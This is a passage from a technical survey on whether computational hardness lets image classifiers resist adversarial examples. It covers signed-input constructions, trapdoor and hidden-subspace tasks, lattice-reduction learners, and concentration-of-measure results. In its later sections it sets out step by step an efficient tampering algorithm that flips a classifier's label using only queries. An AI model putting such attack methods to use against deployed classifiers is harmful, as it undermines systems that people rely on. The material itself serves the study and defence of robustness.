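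This uncertainty affects Construction 7 less than most defences. Any change to the picture invalidates the signature, whether the attacker alters one pixel or rotates the whole image. The guarantee against efficient attackers therefore holds for any measure of change to the picture, as long as the attacker cannot make the key unreadable.

### Real data have a fixed size

For inputs of one fixed size, every finite computation takes constant time, even a search through all 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible CIFAR-10 pictures. Taken literally, "polynomial time" therefore does not rule out any attacker on such a data set. Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use polynomial time only as a coarse approximation of efficiency.

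As in the security game, we can fix this by giving specific numbers. Suppose no attacker of size t can forge a signature with probability above t/2¹²⁸. The proof of Theorem 8 turns any successful attacker into a forger of nearly the same size. An attacker of size 2⁸⁰ then wins with probability at most about α + 2⁻⁴⁸, where α is the classifier's ordinary error rate.

With concrete sizes, the gap becomes a curve of the best success rate against the attacker's computation. In this example, the rate stays near α for sizes far below 2¹²⁸ and reaches that of an unbounded attacker once the attacker can try all 2⁵¹² signatures. For ordinary image classifiers, the curve can rise at much smaller sizes, as the one-pixel attack shows.

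If every picture in a fixed test set has an adversarial example, a circuit can store all the examples. For the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, this takes about 246 million bits, which is far less than 2⁸⁰. Such a circuit exists even if nobody knows how to find the examples, so a claim that no circuit of size 2⁸⁰ succeeds would be false for this test set. The claim could still be true for pictures drawn after the attacker has fixed its circuit. Fresh keys in Construction 7 have another advantage for the same reason, since a circuit could store a signing key that all examples shared.

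*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* likewise uses explicit circuit sizes instead of polynomial time. Its main theorem compares circuits of size S with circuits of size about √S, and if either size is polynomial, so is the other.

### Would cryptography in photographs be surprising?

Degwekar and colleagues have a different reason for doubting that natural tasks contain cryptographic hardness. Suppose some classifier withstands all small changes on at least 90 percent of inputs, but a single efficient algorithm can alter inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right at most 60 percent of the time. The altered inputs from the two classes then form two distributions that differ greatly, but that no efficient test can distinguish. Any such pair that can be sampled efficiently yields a one-way function.

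They would be very surprised if natural image classification tasks yielded one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that where robust classifiers for natural tasks exist, efficient algorithms can learn them, and researchers just haven't found the right one.

This is an argument from plausibility. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't rule out hard learning on images. But it would be surprising if a one-way function got its security from the statistics of photographs. The theorem also assumes that a single altering algorithm works against every learned classifier. If the algorithm may depend on the classifier, a standard argument still gives, for every time limit T, one algorithm that defeats all classifiers running within T. But this algorithm needs more time as T grows, which isn't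 enough for a one-way function.

The argument does not carry over directly from cases where learning is hard to cases where attacking is hard. When learning is hard, an efficient algorithm produces the confusing inputs, which supply the two distributions the proof needs. But if there is a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers, efficient algorithms mostly fail to produce such inputs. By Theorem 18, a gap implies only the weaker conclusion that NP is hard on average.

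It is also much less surprising, because the hard problems in Theorem 18 are formulas that contain the trained classifier's code. For a neural network with millions of parameters, such a formula is enormous and could be hard to solve because of the network, even if the photographs contained nothing resembling cryptography.

The argument does apply to gaps that arise as they do in Construction 7, where whoever generates an example can also produce an adversarial version of it. If an efficient natural process could generate photographs along with adversarial versions of them, and attackers who saw only the photographs could not find such versions, that process would yield a one-way function. Anyone who shares the intuition of Degwekar and colleagues should therefore doubt that photographs contain natural signatures, but has less reason to doubt that adversarial examples could be hard to find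 in some other way.

If the optimistic reading is right, a gap on photographs would also matter less, because defenders could train classifiers that are robust against all attackers and would not need to rely on attackers' computational limits.

### What a single counterexample refutes

A defender of the constructions can accept that they are artificial and still argue that they matter. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the constructions are counterexamples to the general claim that attackers can find errors whenever errors exist. The many successful attacks on neural networks may suggest that claim, but one counterexample refutes it, even a contrived one. Anyone who infers from the existence of adversarial examples that attackers will find them therefore needs a further premise about the data or the classifier.

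Garg and colleagues add that, before their work, no one had proved that computational hardness could help the defender at all. The existing evidence suggested that it didn't, since Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had proved that efficient attackers can find adversarial examples when the coordinates of the input are independent. So even an ad hoc task in which hardness helps the defender was informative.

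They also give a reason to expect hardness elsewhere. The number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so in principle efficient and unbounded search could differ hugely. But a large space can be easy to search. The one-pixel attack needed to try only a tiny share of the possible changes because it used the network's reported probabilities to guide its search. An efficient attacker on a secure signature scheme has no such guidance, because it cannot tell whether a failed forgery was nearly right. A large space is therefore necessary for a gap but is weak evidence of one. Whether the attacker can detect partial progress matters more.

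The proofs behind certified defences assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. Some other defences seem to resist known attacks at distances where nobody has proved them secure. Garg and colleagues also suggest that researchers could develop guarantees against efficient attackers only, and might then prove better bounds for existing defences.

### What a robustness guarantee secures

Such guarantees would be useful, but they would share some limits of existing ones. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make models secure. A certified defence typically reports a radius around the input within which the classifier's answer stays the same. The radius does not show that the answer is correct or that the input is free of tampering. An attacker may already have moved the input into a region where the classifier is consistently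 wrong, and the defence would then report a radius for the wrong answer.

They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and outputs one fixed class with probability 75 percent. Randomised smoothing, a common method, classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from how often each class wins:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most frequent classes (with a margin for sampling error), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With shares of 75 and 25 percent, every input gets a radius of about 0.67σ, even though the classifier has learned nothing.

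A guaranteed radius under one distance may also give little protection under another. The same paper proves that a guarantee of Euclidean radius r on an input with d coordinates covers changes of at most r/√d per coordinate when the attacker may shift every coordinate at once. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, covers shifts of only about 0.009 per value.

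Cullen and colleagues accept that any improvement in robustness still helps, but they worry that the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other protections. They also point out that an attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search.

Construction 7 avoids one of these limits because a valid signature is evidence that nobody has altered the content since it was signed, which a radius cannot provide. But the signature does not show that the classifier's answer is correct, and the classifier still mislabels a share α of unaltered inputs. A guarantee against efficient attackers on ordinary photographs, without signatures, would have all the limits that Cullen and colleagues describe and would also depend on an unproved assumption about computation.

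### Smaller models against weaker attackers

Later work suggests that assuming an efficient attacker may also allow a smaller model. In the 2022 task by Garg and colleagues, a model with no learned parameters withstands efficient attackers, but withstanding unbounded attackers requires a model that stores a long secret string. In their first version, each input had to use the whole string to hide a backup copy of the label, so the inputs were about as long as the string, and a large model needed equally large inputs.

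They removed this restriction by letting a short random code in each input select a few positions of the string, so that the backup copy depends only on those positions. Different inputs select different positions, so a model still has to store most of the string to be reliable. The required model can therefore be larger than the input by any chosen polynomial factor. This is closer to practice, where networks with millions of parameters classify images made up of a few thousand values.

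The same paper shows that limits on the learner have the opposite effect. On another task, efficient learning algorithms need much larger models than unbounded ones do, and even larger models if the result must be robust. Garg and colleagues state that their results don't imply anything about all learning problems, and they leave open whether real-world problems behave this way.

### A theorem about every learnable task

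Unlike these constructions, the main theorem of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* covers every classification task that circuits of some size S can learn, whether or not anyone designed it. The attacker's inputs need not be close to natural ones, but a defender may flag suspicious inputs. For an allowed error rate ε, at least one of the following exists:

- **A watermark.** The owner of a classifier can later expose copies of it by asking questions that look like ordinary inputs. Someone who copied the classifier and has little computation gets more than a share 2ε wrong, while someone with enough computation to train a separate model can do better.
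- **A defence.** A classifier with error at most ε comes with a test for suspicious inputs. Every sufficiently small attacker either causes errors on at most 7ε of its inputs or triggers the test.
- **A transferable attack.** One attacker produces inputs that look natural and on which every defender within the size limit gets more than 2ε wrong.

| | Size of the winning side | Size of the opponents it defeats |
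|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Below about √S / log S |
| Defence | About S | Below about √S / log S |
| Transferable attack | S | Up to S |

The proof sets up a game in which one player plants a watermark and the other tries to remove it. Each player may choose any circuit within its size limit. Because the number of such circuits is finite, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of possibly random strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If the remover does well enough at equilibrium, a defender can run the remover's strategy on incoming inputs and raise an alarm when the resulting answers often differ from the classifier's. Otherwise, there is a watermark or a transferable attack. The theorem guarantees a defense, a watermark or a transferable attack only for a certain share of input lengths n, not for every large n.

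The resource bounds lead to a rule of thumb that a defender should be prepared to use about T² computation to withstand an attacker with computation T. For example, an attacker who runs a processor at 10¹⁵ operations per second for one second has T = 10¹⁵. The defender would need about 10³⁰ operations, which would take a million such processors more than 30 years.

The later two-way theorem by Gluch and colleagues shows that the watermark is unnecessary if the winning side may have quadratically more computation than its opponents. The older proof also gives a result without the watermark, but with much weaker numbers. For attacks that cause errors on 21 percent of inputs, the older proof allows defenders to flag attacks and natural inputs at rates that differ by up to 58 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the new proof. The share of the attacker's inputs that a successful defence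 may get wrong falls from 92 to 54 percent, which is still more than half. Gluch and colleagues also construct a generative task, in which an input can have many valid answers, that has neither an attack nor a defence when the difference in computation is slightly less than quadratic.

The argument about surprise is relevant to the older theorem, where the transferable attack needs no more computation than the defenders have. Such an attack implies a pair of distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Someone who considers cryptography in photographs implausible could therefore rule out a transferable attack and expect a watermark or a defence. In the newer theorem, the attacker is much larger than the defenders, so the implication no longer applies. Even in the older setting, it is unclear whether the pair yields ordinary cryptography, because sampling from it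 may require examples from the task.

Both theorems apply to photographs if circuits of the stated size can learn the task, but they don't determine which option holds. A defence that works against efficient attackers doesn't show that the classifier is robust only against them, because it might withstand unbounded attackers too, as happens for some simple classes of tasks.

### From possible to probable

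The existence proofs show that a gap is possible if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but not how likely it is that photographs have one. Garg and colleagues designed their task to make the proof work, rather than sampling it from the problems people care about. Any number of further designed tasks would still not give that probability.

The proof of Theorem 8 is valid whether or not photographs contain something that works like a signature. It shows that hardness can help a defender, and how. But readers who already thought this possible get no reason from the proof alone to think it more likely for photographs.

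## Does the hardness survive when the data are less contrived?

The signatures and keys that Garg and colleagues add to their examples are easy to spot, but other researchers have found computational hardness in data that look like random bits or ordinary statistical noise. Almost all of this work is about learners that cannot find a robust classifier although one exists. It is only indirectly relevant to attackers, because it shows that data can look ordinary and still contain structure that no efficient algorithm can use.

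### Three tasks, from secret primes to Gaussian noise

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built the most artificial of the three tasks. One class consists of random bit strings. The other consists of outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs recognisable. The designer picks two large primes p and q, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and computes N = pq. The seed determines a starting number x₀ that is a square modulo N, where "modulo" means that only the remainder after division by N counts. Each further number is a square root of the one before:

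xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁² mod N, where xᵢ₊₁ is itself a square modulo N

The generator outputs 1 if the new number is odd and 0 if it is even. If p = 3 and q = 11, then N = 33. If the starting number is 4, the next four numbers are 31, 25, 16 and 4, so the generator outputs 1, 1, 0, 0.

Each example in this class contains the seed followed by the generator's output. Anyone who knows the primes p and q can compute the square roots and check the bits. Without the primes, every efficient test does little better than guessing if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares without knowing the factors. As in other tasks of this kind, one added coordinate reveals the label on untouched examples.

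A robust classifier exists because the generator has so few possible outputs that a random string is almost certainly far from all of them. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues describe this classifier as efficient, but Degwekar and colleagues point out that the trapdoor only recognises undamaged outputs. A classifier could try undoing every possible set of flipped bits, but this means checking about 167 million strings for up to three flips in a 1,000-bit string, and the number soon becomes unmanageable as the attacker is allowed more flips. Encoding the output with an error-correcting code solves the problem, but makes the task even more artificial.

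The task is also hard only if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, and it fails if someone can factor N. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, rely on different mathematics and are not affected. These findings do not show that the quadratic residuosity assumption has failed, but they are a reason to look for tasks that do not depend on factoring.

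**Noisy parity.** In the task that Degwekar and colleagues consider more natural, the first class consists of codewords and the second of flipped codewords. A codeword is any string of 8n bits that passes 2n parity checks, each of which requires an even number of ones in certain positions. The task needs no added coordinate, because a learner with enough clean examples can work out the checks by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. The learner can even generate new examples, since adding two codewords bit by bit, without carrying, gives another codeword.

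An attacker can ruin this approach by flipping about √n/3 bits at random. The learner then faces a version of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. But the designer knows n extra checks that follow from the original ones, each involving an odd number of positions, about √n/3. Clean strings of the first class pass all of these sparse checks, while those of the second class fail them all because flipping an odd number of bits changes the parity.

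For n = 3,600, each sparse check covers 19 positions, and each position almost certainly appears in at most 19 checks. An attacker who flips 60 bits can therefore change the result of at most 1,140 of the 3,600 checks, and a majority vote still gives the right label. These sizes only illustrate the arithmetic, and security would need much longer strings. If the attacker may flip about a quarter of the bits, no efficient robust classifier exists under a stronger assumption, although an inefficient one does.

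A learner can thus model a distribution well enough to generate new examples and still be unable to classify them robustly. The situation is similar for photographs, where image generators are far ahead of robust classifiers, but that does not mean photographs contain hidden parity checks.

The evidence for this kind of hardness is also incomplete. Cryptographers would like a proof that random instances are as hard as the worst ones. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) makes progress towards this for learning parity with little noise, but relies on a non-standard assumption that apparently nobody has studied independently.

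**A hidden subspace.** The least artificial task comes from the earlier paper by Bubeck and colleagues and uses neither keys nor codes. Each example is a list of d real numbers. In most directions of this d-dimensional space, the examples follow a standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In a few hidden directions, they cluster around particular values, which differ between the two classes. A classifier that knows these directions can separate the classes even after sizeable changes to the examples.

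The clusters are hard to notice because of moment matching. The moments of a distribution are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. Suppose that, along one hidden direction, the first class takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. The second class takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. All odd moments are zero, and the even ones are:

| Distribution | Average of x² | Average of x⁴ | Average of x⁶ |
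|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, √3 and −√3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The two-point distribution matches the first three moments of the Gaussian, and the three-point distribution matches the first five. In general, k suitably chosen points match the first 2k − 1 moments. Bubeck and colleagues use m points for one class and m + 1 for the other. They place the points at least about 1/√m apart and blur each one with Gaussian noise of width about 1/m.

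The obvious way to find the hidden directions is to test the first moment that differs from the Gaussian's. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, estimate that this method needs roughly dᵐ⁺¹ examples in d dimensions when m moments match. For 100 dimensions and 19 matching moments, that is about 10⁴⁰ examples.

The hidden-subspace task also has an added coordinate that reveals the label. It is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so any change larger than ρ can erase the difference. In this respect the task is more contrived than noisy parity, although the rest of its data look more like ordinary measurements.

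### What the statistical query model covers

Bubeck and colleagues' bound for learners that only query averages is a result in the statistical query model. Such a learner chooses a function that assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. A learner with ordinary data can simulate T such queries with roughly T/τ² examples. For 1,000 queries with τ = 0.01, that is about 10 million examples.

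The proof uses a very large set of possible hidden subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. Each query can distinguish the data from a plain Gaussian for only a tiny fraction of these subspaces. For the rest, the Gaussian's average is an acceptable answer, so the learner finds out almost nothing, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

This bound requires no unproved assumption, but it does not apply to every efficient algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues include stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, among the methods covered by the statistical query model. But Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, point out that this method can in principle inspect each example individually, so a bound in the model does not strictly rule out its success. Gaussian elimination is a clear exception,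 since it solves noiseless parity problems, which are hard in the statistical query model.

Bubeck and colleagues believe that their task is hard for all efficient algorithms. But they call whether a similar result holds for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. They consider it particularly difficult because the concept of a natural distribution is "fuzzy". Researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images should look like.

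### Lattice algorithms find hidden directions

In 2018, the only known problems that were exponentially hard in the statistical query model but had efficient algorithms involved linear equations over finite number systems. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that finding an efficient algorithm outside that model for their real-valued task would be a remarkable breakthrough. Within a few years, other researchers found efficient algorithms for closely related tasks with no noise in the hidden direction.

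These algorithms use lattice reduction. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm efficiently finds a fairly short nonzero vector in a d-dimensional lattice, at most 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one.

Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, apply LLL to examples that are Gaussian in every direction except one, where the value is always exactly 1 or −1. Take a small case with the three examples (0.2, 1.1), (−1.56, −0.08) and (1.16, 0.38). Three vectors in a plane always satisfy a linear relation, which anyone can compute. Here, the first vector minus 2.4 times the second minus 3.4 times the third is zero. The same relation must hold for the hidden values x₁, x₂ and x₃:

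x₁ − 2.4x₂ − 3.4x₃ = 0

The only solutions whose values are all 1 or −1 are (1, −1, 1) and its negative. The learner can then find the hidden direction, (0.6, 0.8), or its opposite by solving ordinary linear equations.

With three examples, the learner can try all eight combinations of signs. With 101 examples in 100 dimensions, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations, but LLL finds the right one efficiently. In d dimensions, the algorithm by Zadik and colleagues needs only d + 1 examples, while the best earlier efficient methods needed about d². They prove that d − 1 examples are too few for any method, however much computation it uses.

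Diakonikolas and Kane independently found a similar algorithm. It also works when the hidden values are whole-number combinations of a few known numbers, which includes the case where they come from a small known set. For this approach to work on the task by Bubeck and colleagues, the points must be extremely sharp but need not be evenly spaced.

Researchers took longer to establish which lower bounds these algorithms beat. Song and colleagues had already used LLL to learn a periodic function that was hard according to statistical query bounds. The algorithm by Zadik and colleagues beat bounds for two other restricted families of algorithms, but not the statistical query bounds known at the time, which assumed blurred clusters and gave no information about exact values.

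*SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (Ding and Hua, 2023) then proved a statistical query bound for a noise-free problem that LLL solves. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) extended such bounds to discrete distributions in general. If the hidden values match many moments of a Gaussian, a statistical query learner needs either extremely precise answers or exponentially many queries. But LLL needs only about as many examples as there are dimensions, however many moments match.

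### A little noise restores the hardness

The lattice algorithms work only if the relation between the hidden values is almost exact. If noise shifts the sum in the 100-dimensional case by up to 0.01, and the sums for all sign combinations spread over a range of about 20, then about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations fit the relation equally well. Further examples would rule out the wrong ones, but the learner still needs an efficient way to find the right one.

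Diakonikolas and Kane explain how much noise their method can tolerate. LLL may return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one, and among the many vectors of that length, some nearly satisfy the relation by chance. The true values stand out only if the noise is smaller than the errors of these accidental solutions. With d + 1 examples, the noise must be exponentially small in d². With 2d examples, many relations must hold at once, so accidental solutions are rarer and the noise need only be exponentially small in d. The blur in the task by Bubeck and colleagues, however, shrinks only polynomially.

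The evidence that this problem is hard is stronger than the failure of one algorithm. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors, and much of lattice-based cryptography depends on its hardness. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version with Gaussian data. In one form, the examples lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a hidden direction, like a stack of pancakes. The layers are about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick, where γ sets their density and β sets the noise.

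If γ is at least 2√n in n dimensions, and γ/β grows at most polynomially, an efficient algorithm for detecting the layers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving certain problems on every lattice. Cryptographers believe no such quantum algorithm exists. For evenly spaced layers, this answers Bubeck and colleagues' open question of whether such tasks are hard for all efficient algorithms. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later connected the problem directly to ordinary learning with errors.

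The layers must be close together. In 10,000 dimensions they are at most 1/200 apart, so a robust classifier based on one hidden direction could tolerate only tiny changes. Bruna and colleagues show that the problem remains hard with many hidden directions, and that using many can increase the distance between clusters to about the width of the Gaussian.

Song and colleagues work out how the difficulty depends on noise for the function cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩), which repeats like a wave along a hidden direction w. An adversary may change each observed value by up to β.

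| Noise β | What a learner can do |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nothing, because the noise can hide the function completely |
| A small constant | Learn the function from few examples in exponential time |
| Shrinking polynomially with d | The same, but no efficient algorithm exists if the lattice assumption holds and γ is at least 2√d |
| Below about exp(−d³) | Learn the function efficiently from d + 1 examples |

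Noise does not make every such problem hard. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) disproves a precise form of what many researchers had expected, that if simple polynomial tests cannot detect a hidden signal, no efficient algorithm can detect it in a noisy version of the data. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes a case where these tests fail but the leading eigenvalue of a matrix reveals the signal despite the noise. Evidence based on restricted families of algorithms is therefore weaker than the evidence for the layered data, which comes from lattice problems.

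These results mean that lattice methods would probably fail on photographs because of noise. Each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture takes one of 256 levels, so rounding alone can shift it by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and camera noise adds to this error. An algorithm that tolerates only errors exponentially small in the number of dimensions, here 3,072, could not use a hidden relation between such values.

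But the noise has to affect the hidden direction. The data in the problem that Zadik and colleagues solve have a lot of Gaussian noise, but none along that direction. Text and program code consist of exact symbols, so algebraic methods might find an exact relation in them if one existed.

Noise can hide existing layers in the data from efficient learners, but it does not create them. If the noise is larger than the distance between layers, it erases them even for learners with unlimited computation. The lattice results therefore make hardness in noisy data more plausible only if there is a separate reason to expect such layers.

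### Natural instances of hard problems

People have often found good solutions to practical instances of problems that are hard in general. These problems are usually NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for every instance of one would give efficient algorithms for all problems in NP. But NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, and those that arise in practice may be much easier.

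Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just three units can fit a given set of labelled examples. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the networks still fitted the training data perfectly. These networks had many more parameters than training examples, so fitting them was a different problem from fitting the three-unit network. By contrast, the wave function that Song and colleagues study is hard to learn from noisy values even when the inputs are plain Gaussian, although a network with one hidden layer can approximate it well.

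**Industrial satisfiability.** Satisfiability was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, yet engineers regularly check computer chip designs by running solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Carlos Ansótegui and colleagues reported in 2012 that the variables in industrial formulas tend to form groups with relatively few links between them, a structure that random formulas mostly lack. This structure may help explain why solvers do so well on industrial formulas.

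Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-complete in a simplified model, where the protein is a chain of two kinds of units on a grid. In a blind test in 2020, the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbones of real proteins with a median error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. It had learned from known structures and did not need to solve the energy problem for arbitrary chains.

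These successes show that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to natural instances. They fit the view of Degwekar and colleagues that cryptographic hardness in photographs would be surprising. But people notice mainly the instances they managed to solve. Engineers reformulate or abandon formulas their solvers cannot finish, and researchers seldom publish networks that failed to train. AlphaFold's training data came from proteins whose structures experimenters had been able to determine.

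Hard instances also occur in practice. Given a message and its encryption under a modern cipher, one can write a satisfiability formula whose solution is the secret key, and solvers do not find such keys. These formulas are hard because cryptographers designed the ciphers to be hard to break. The industrial formulas that solvers handle well mostly come from designs that engineers wanted to understand.

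Robust image classification is still unsolved for large systems. Successes on other problems make it reasonable to keep looking for an algorithm, but they do not show that one exists.

### Attackers have an easy job on these tasks

In the trapdoor and hidden-subspace tasks, an attacker only needs to overwrite the coordinate that reveals the label. In the noisy-parity task, flipping a few random bits is enough. Degwekar and colleagues require an efficient attacker in their definition because adversarial examples that nobody can find are less of a concern. On their noisy-parity task, every efficiently learned classifier does little better than chance on the altered examples. The hardness therefore helps the attacker, and these tasks don't give an example of a learned classifier that is robust only against efficient attackers.

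If the defender were given the hidden direction in the layered data, an attacker who had only examples would not know where to aim a small change. But in the security game of Garg and colleagues, the attacker can query the classifier. It could move from an example of one class towards an example of the other until the label changes, and then test small steps in each coordinate to work out the direction of the boundary. This takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. An attacker with the classifier's code could read the direction from it.

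Hardness that depends on a hidden direction would not be enough to protect a classifier on natural data, because the protection ends once the attacker learns the direction. Signatures avoid this problem because the classifier that checks them contains no secret.

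## For which distributions can such structure be ruled out?

When the coordinates of an input are independent, an efficient attacker needs at most a constant factor more changes than an unbounded one. Computational hardness therefore gives the defender almost no protection, whatever classifier they use. This follows from concentration of measure, a fact of probability theory that researchers have turned into an attack.

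### Errors lie close to almost every input

Suppose a classifier for strings of 10,000 independent fair bits is wrong only on strings with more than 5,116 ones, which make up about 1 percent of all strings. Since 99 percent of strings have at least 4,884 ones, an attacker who may turn 233 zeros into ones can fool the classifier on all of those strings.

Something similar happens for errors of any shape. Concentration of measure means that nearly every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including all product distributions, which are those with independent coordinates. If a set S has probability at least ε, then all but a share δ of random points can reach S by changing at most a constant times this many of their n coordinates:

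√(n · ln(1/(εδ)))

With n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 303 before the constant. A coordinate can be a bit, a number or a longer block of data.

An error can be nearby but hard to find. In the example, flipping 303 random bits of a string with 5,000 ones typically changes the number of ones by about 17, but the attacker needs to increase it by 117. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) prove in *Computational Concentration of Measure* that for some sets S, an attacker needs exponentially many queries if it chooses them all in advance or queries only inputs within its budget. An efficient attack that works on every product distribution therefore has to use earlier answers to choose later queries, and has to query some inputs outside its budget.

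### How the tampering algorithm works

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found the first such attack in 2018. Its average budget is (2/ε) · √(n · ln(2/δ)), which is small enough when the classifier's error rate ε is large. But for the numbers above, it is about 46,000 changes, more than the input has coordinates. Etesami and colleagues reduced the budget to the order of √(n · ln(1/(εδ))), which matches concentration of measure up to a constant.

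Their algorithm goes through the coordinates once, from first to last. It keeps track of the chance that the finished input would land in S if the attacker drew all remaining coordinates at random. At the start, this chance is ε. For each coordinate, the attacker does the following:

1. Find the value v* that gives the highest chance.
2. If v* raises the chance by a factor of at least e^λ, write v*.
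3. Otherwise, look at the original value. If keeping it would lower the chance by a factor of at least e^λ, write v* instead.
4. Otherwise, keep the original value.

In the example, a good choice of λ is about 0.03, so the attacker reacts when a value changes the chance by about 3 percent. After the last coordinate, nothing is left to draw, so the chance is either 0 or 1. Step 3 replaces any value that would make it 0, so the chance is 1 and the finished input lies in S.

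To bound the number of changes K, Etesami and colleagues follow the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise from ln ε to 0. Each change is worth at least λ. The values that the attacker keeps are random draws, and each coordinate can lower the logarithm by at most λ²/2 on average. For the average number of changes E[K], this gives:

λ · E[K] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

With the best λ, √(2 ln(1/ε)/n), the attack makes at most √(2n · ln(1/ε)) changes on average. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is again about 303, now with the constant included. The bound on unlucky cases implies that at most 1 percent of inputs require more than 607 changes.

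The 2018 algorithm used differences between chances instead of ratios. If the error rate is 1 percent, a single coordinate can lower the chance of an error from 0.01 to 0, a small difference that leaves the attacker no chance of success. To catch such cases, the attacker has to react to much smaller differences, so the older algorithm's budget grows quickly as the error rate falls.

The attacker estimates each chance by completing the input at random many times and counting how often the result lands in S. Small chances take more samples to estimate, so the attacker gives up if the chance falls far below ε, but it rarely falls that low. The total time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

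A polynomial-time attack can still be impractical. In the example, the proof requires estimates so accurate that the attacker would need more than 10³⁰ samples per coordinate, which exceeds even 2⁸⁰ operations. An attacker who accepts relative errors of about 1 percent needs only about a million samples to estimate a probability of 0.01, and about 2 × 10¹⁰ queries for the whole string. The proof does not cover such rough estimates, but they may well be good enough in practice.

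To recognise errors, the attacker needs the correct labels of the inputs it tries. But S can be any set whose members the attacker can recognise, such as the inputs to which the classifier gives a particular label. If the classifier gives each of two labels to at least 1 percent of inputs, the attacker can switch almost any input from one label to the other using only queries to the classifier. Refusing to answer suspicious inputs doesn't help the defender, because the attacker aims for inputs that the classifier answers.

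Construction 7, the task with signed examples, has a gap even at budgets proportional to n. No product distribution can have such a gap, because efficient attackers succeed on almost every input once the budget reaches a few times √n. The theorem allows a gap only at smaller budgets, where an unbounded attacker may succeed while the algorithm needs more changes than the budget permits.

The same argument applies to the true labels. If two classes each contain at least 1 percent of inputs, almost every input is within a few hundred changes of one with a different true label. This breaks the usual assumption that permitted changes preserve the true label. People don't see a cat turn into a dog when a few pixels change, so photographs cannot be concentrated in this way at small budgets.

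### When coordinates depend on each other

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and each word in a sentence limits what can follow. When coordinates depend on each other like this, the algorithm fails at step 4, where the attacker keeps original values and relies on them being random draws given everything before them. Once the attacker has changed an earlier coordinate, the later original values may no longer fit the changed one.

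An extreme case is a string that repeats one fair bit n times. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the string of all ones, and the attacker starts from all zeros. Setting the first bit to 1 raises the chance of an error from one half to 1, but only because every later bit would then also be 1. The attacker has tampered once, but the result differs from the original in all n places.

Etesami and colleagues prove a version for dependent coordinates, in which each coordinate is drawn only after the attacker has had a chance to alter the previous ones. This fits protocols where several parties toss a coin together by sending messages in turn, because later parties respond to the altered messages. A finished photograph is different because changing one pixel leaves the others as they were. Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

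In the repeated-bit example, dependence protects the defender against every attacker, because reaching an error takes n changes. In Construction 7, if the key block comes first, then the picture, then the signature, an algorithm that changes a pixel would have to draw a signature that fits the new picture under the old key, which amounts to forgery. The theorem for dependent coordinates assumes that the attacker can draw the next coordinate given any values of the earlier ones, which an efficient attacker can't do here. Dependence can thus lead to information-theoretic robustness, computational robustness, or neither.

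Some distributions with dependent coordinates are still vulnerable. The coordinates of a random point on a sphere depend on each other because their squares sum to a fixed number, but Etesami and colleagues extend the attack to this case. They rescale the point to a random length, which makes its coordinates independent Gaussians, and then attack those.

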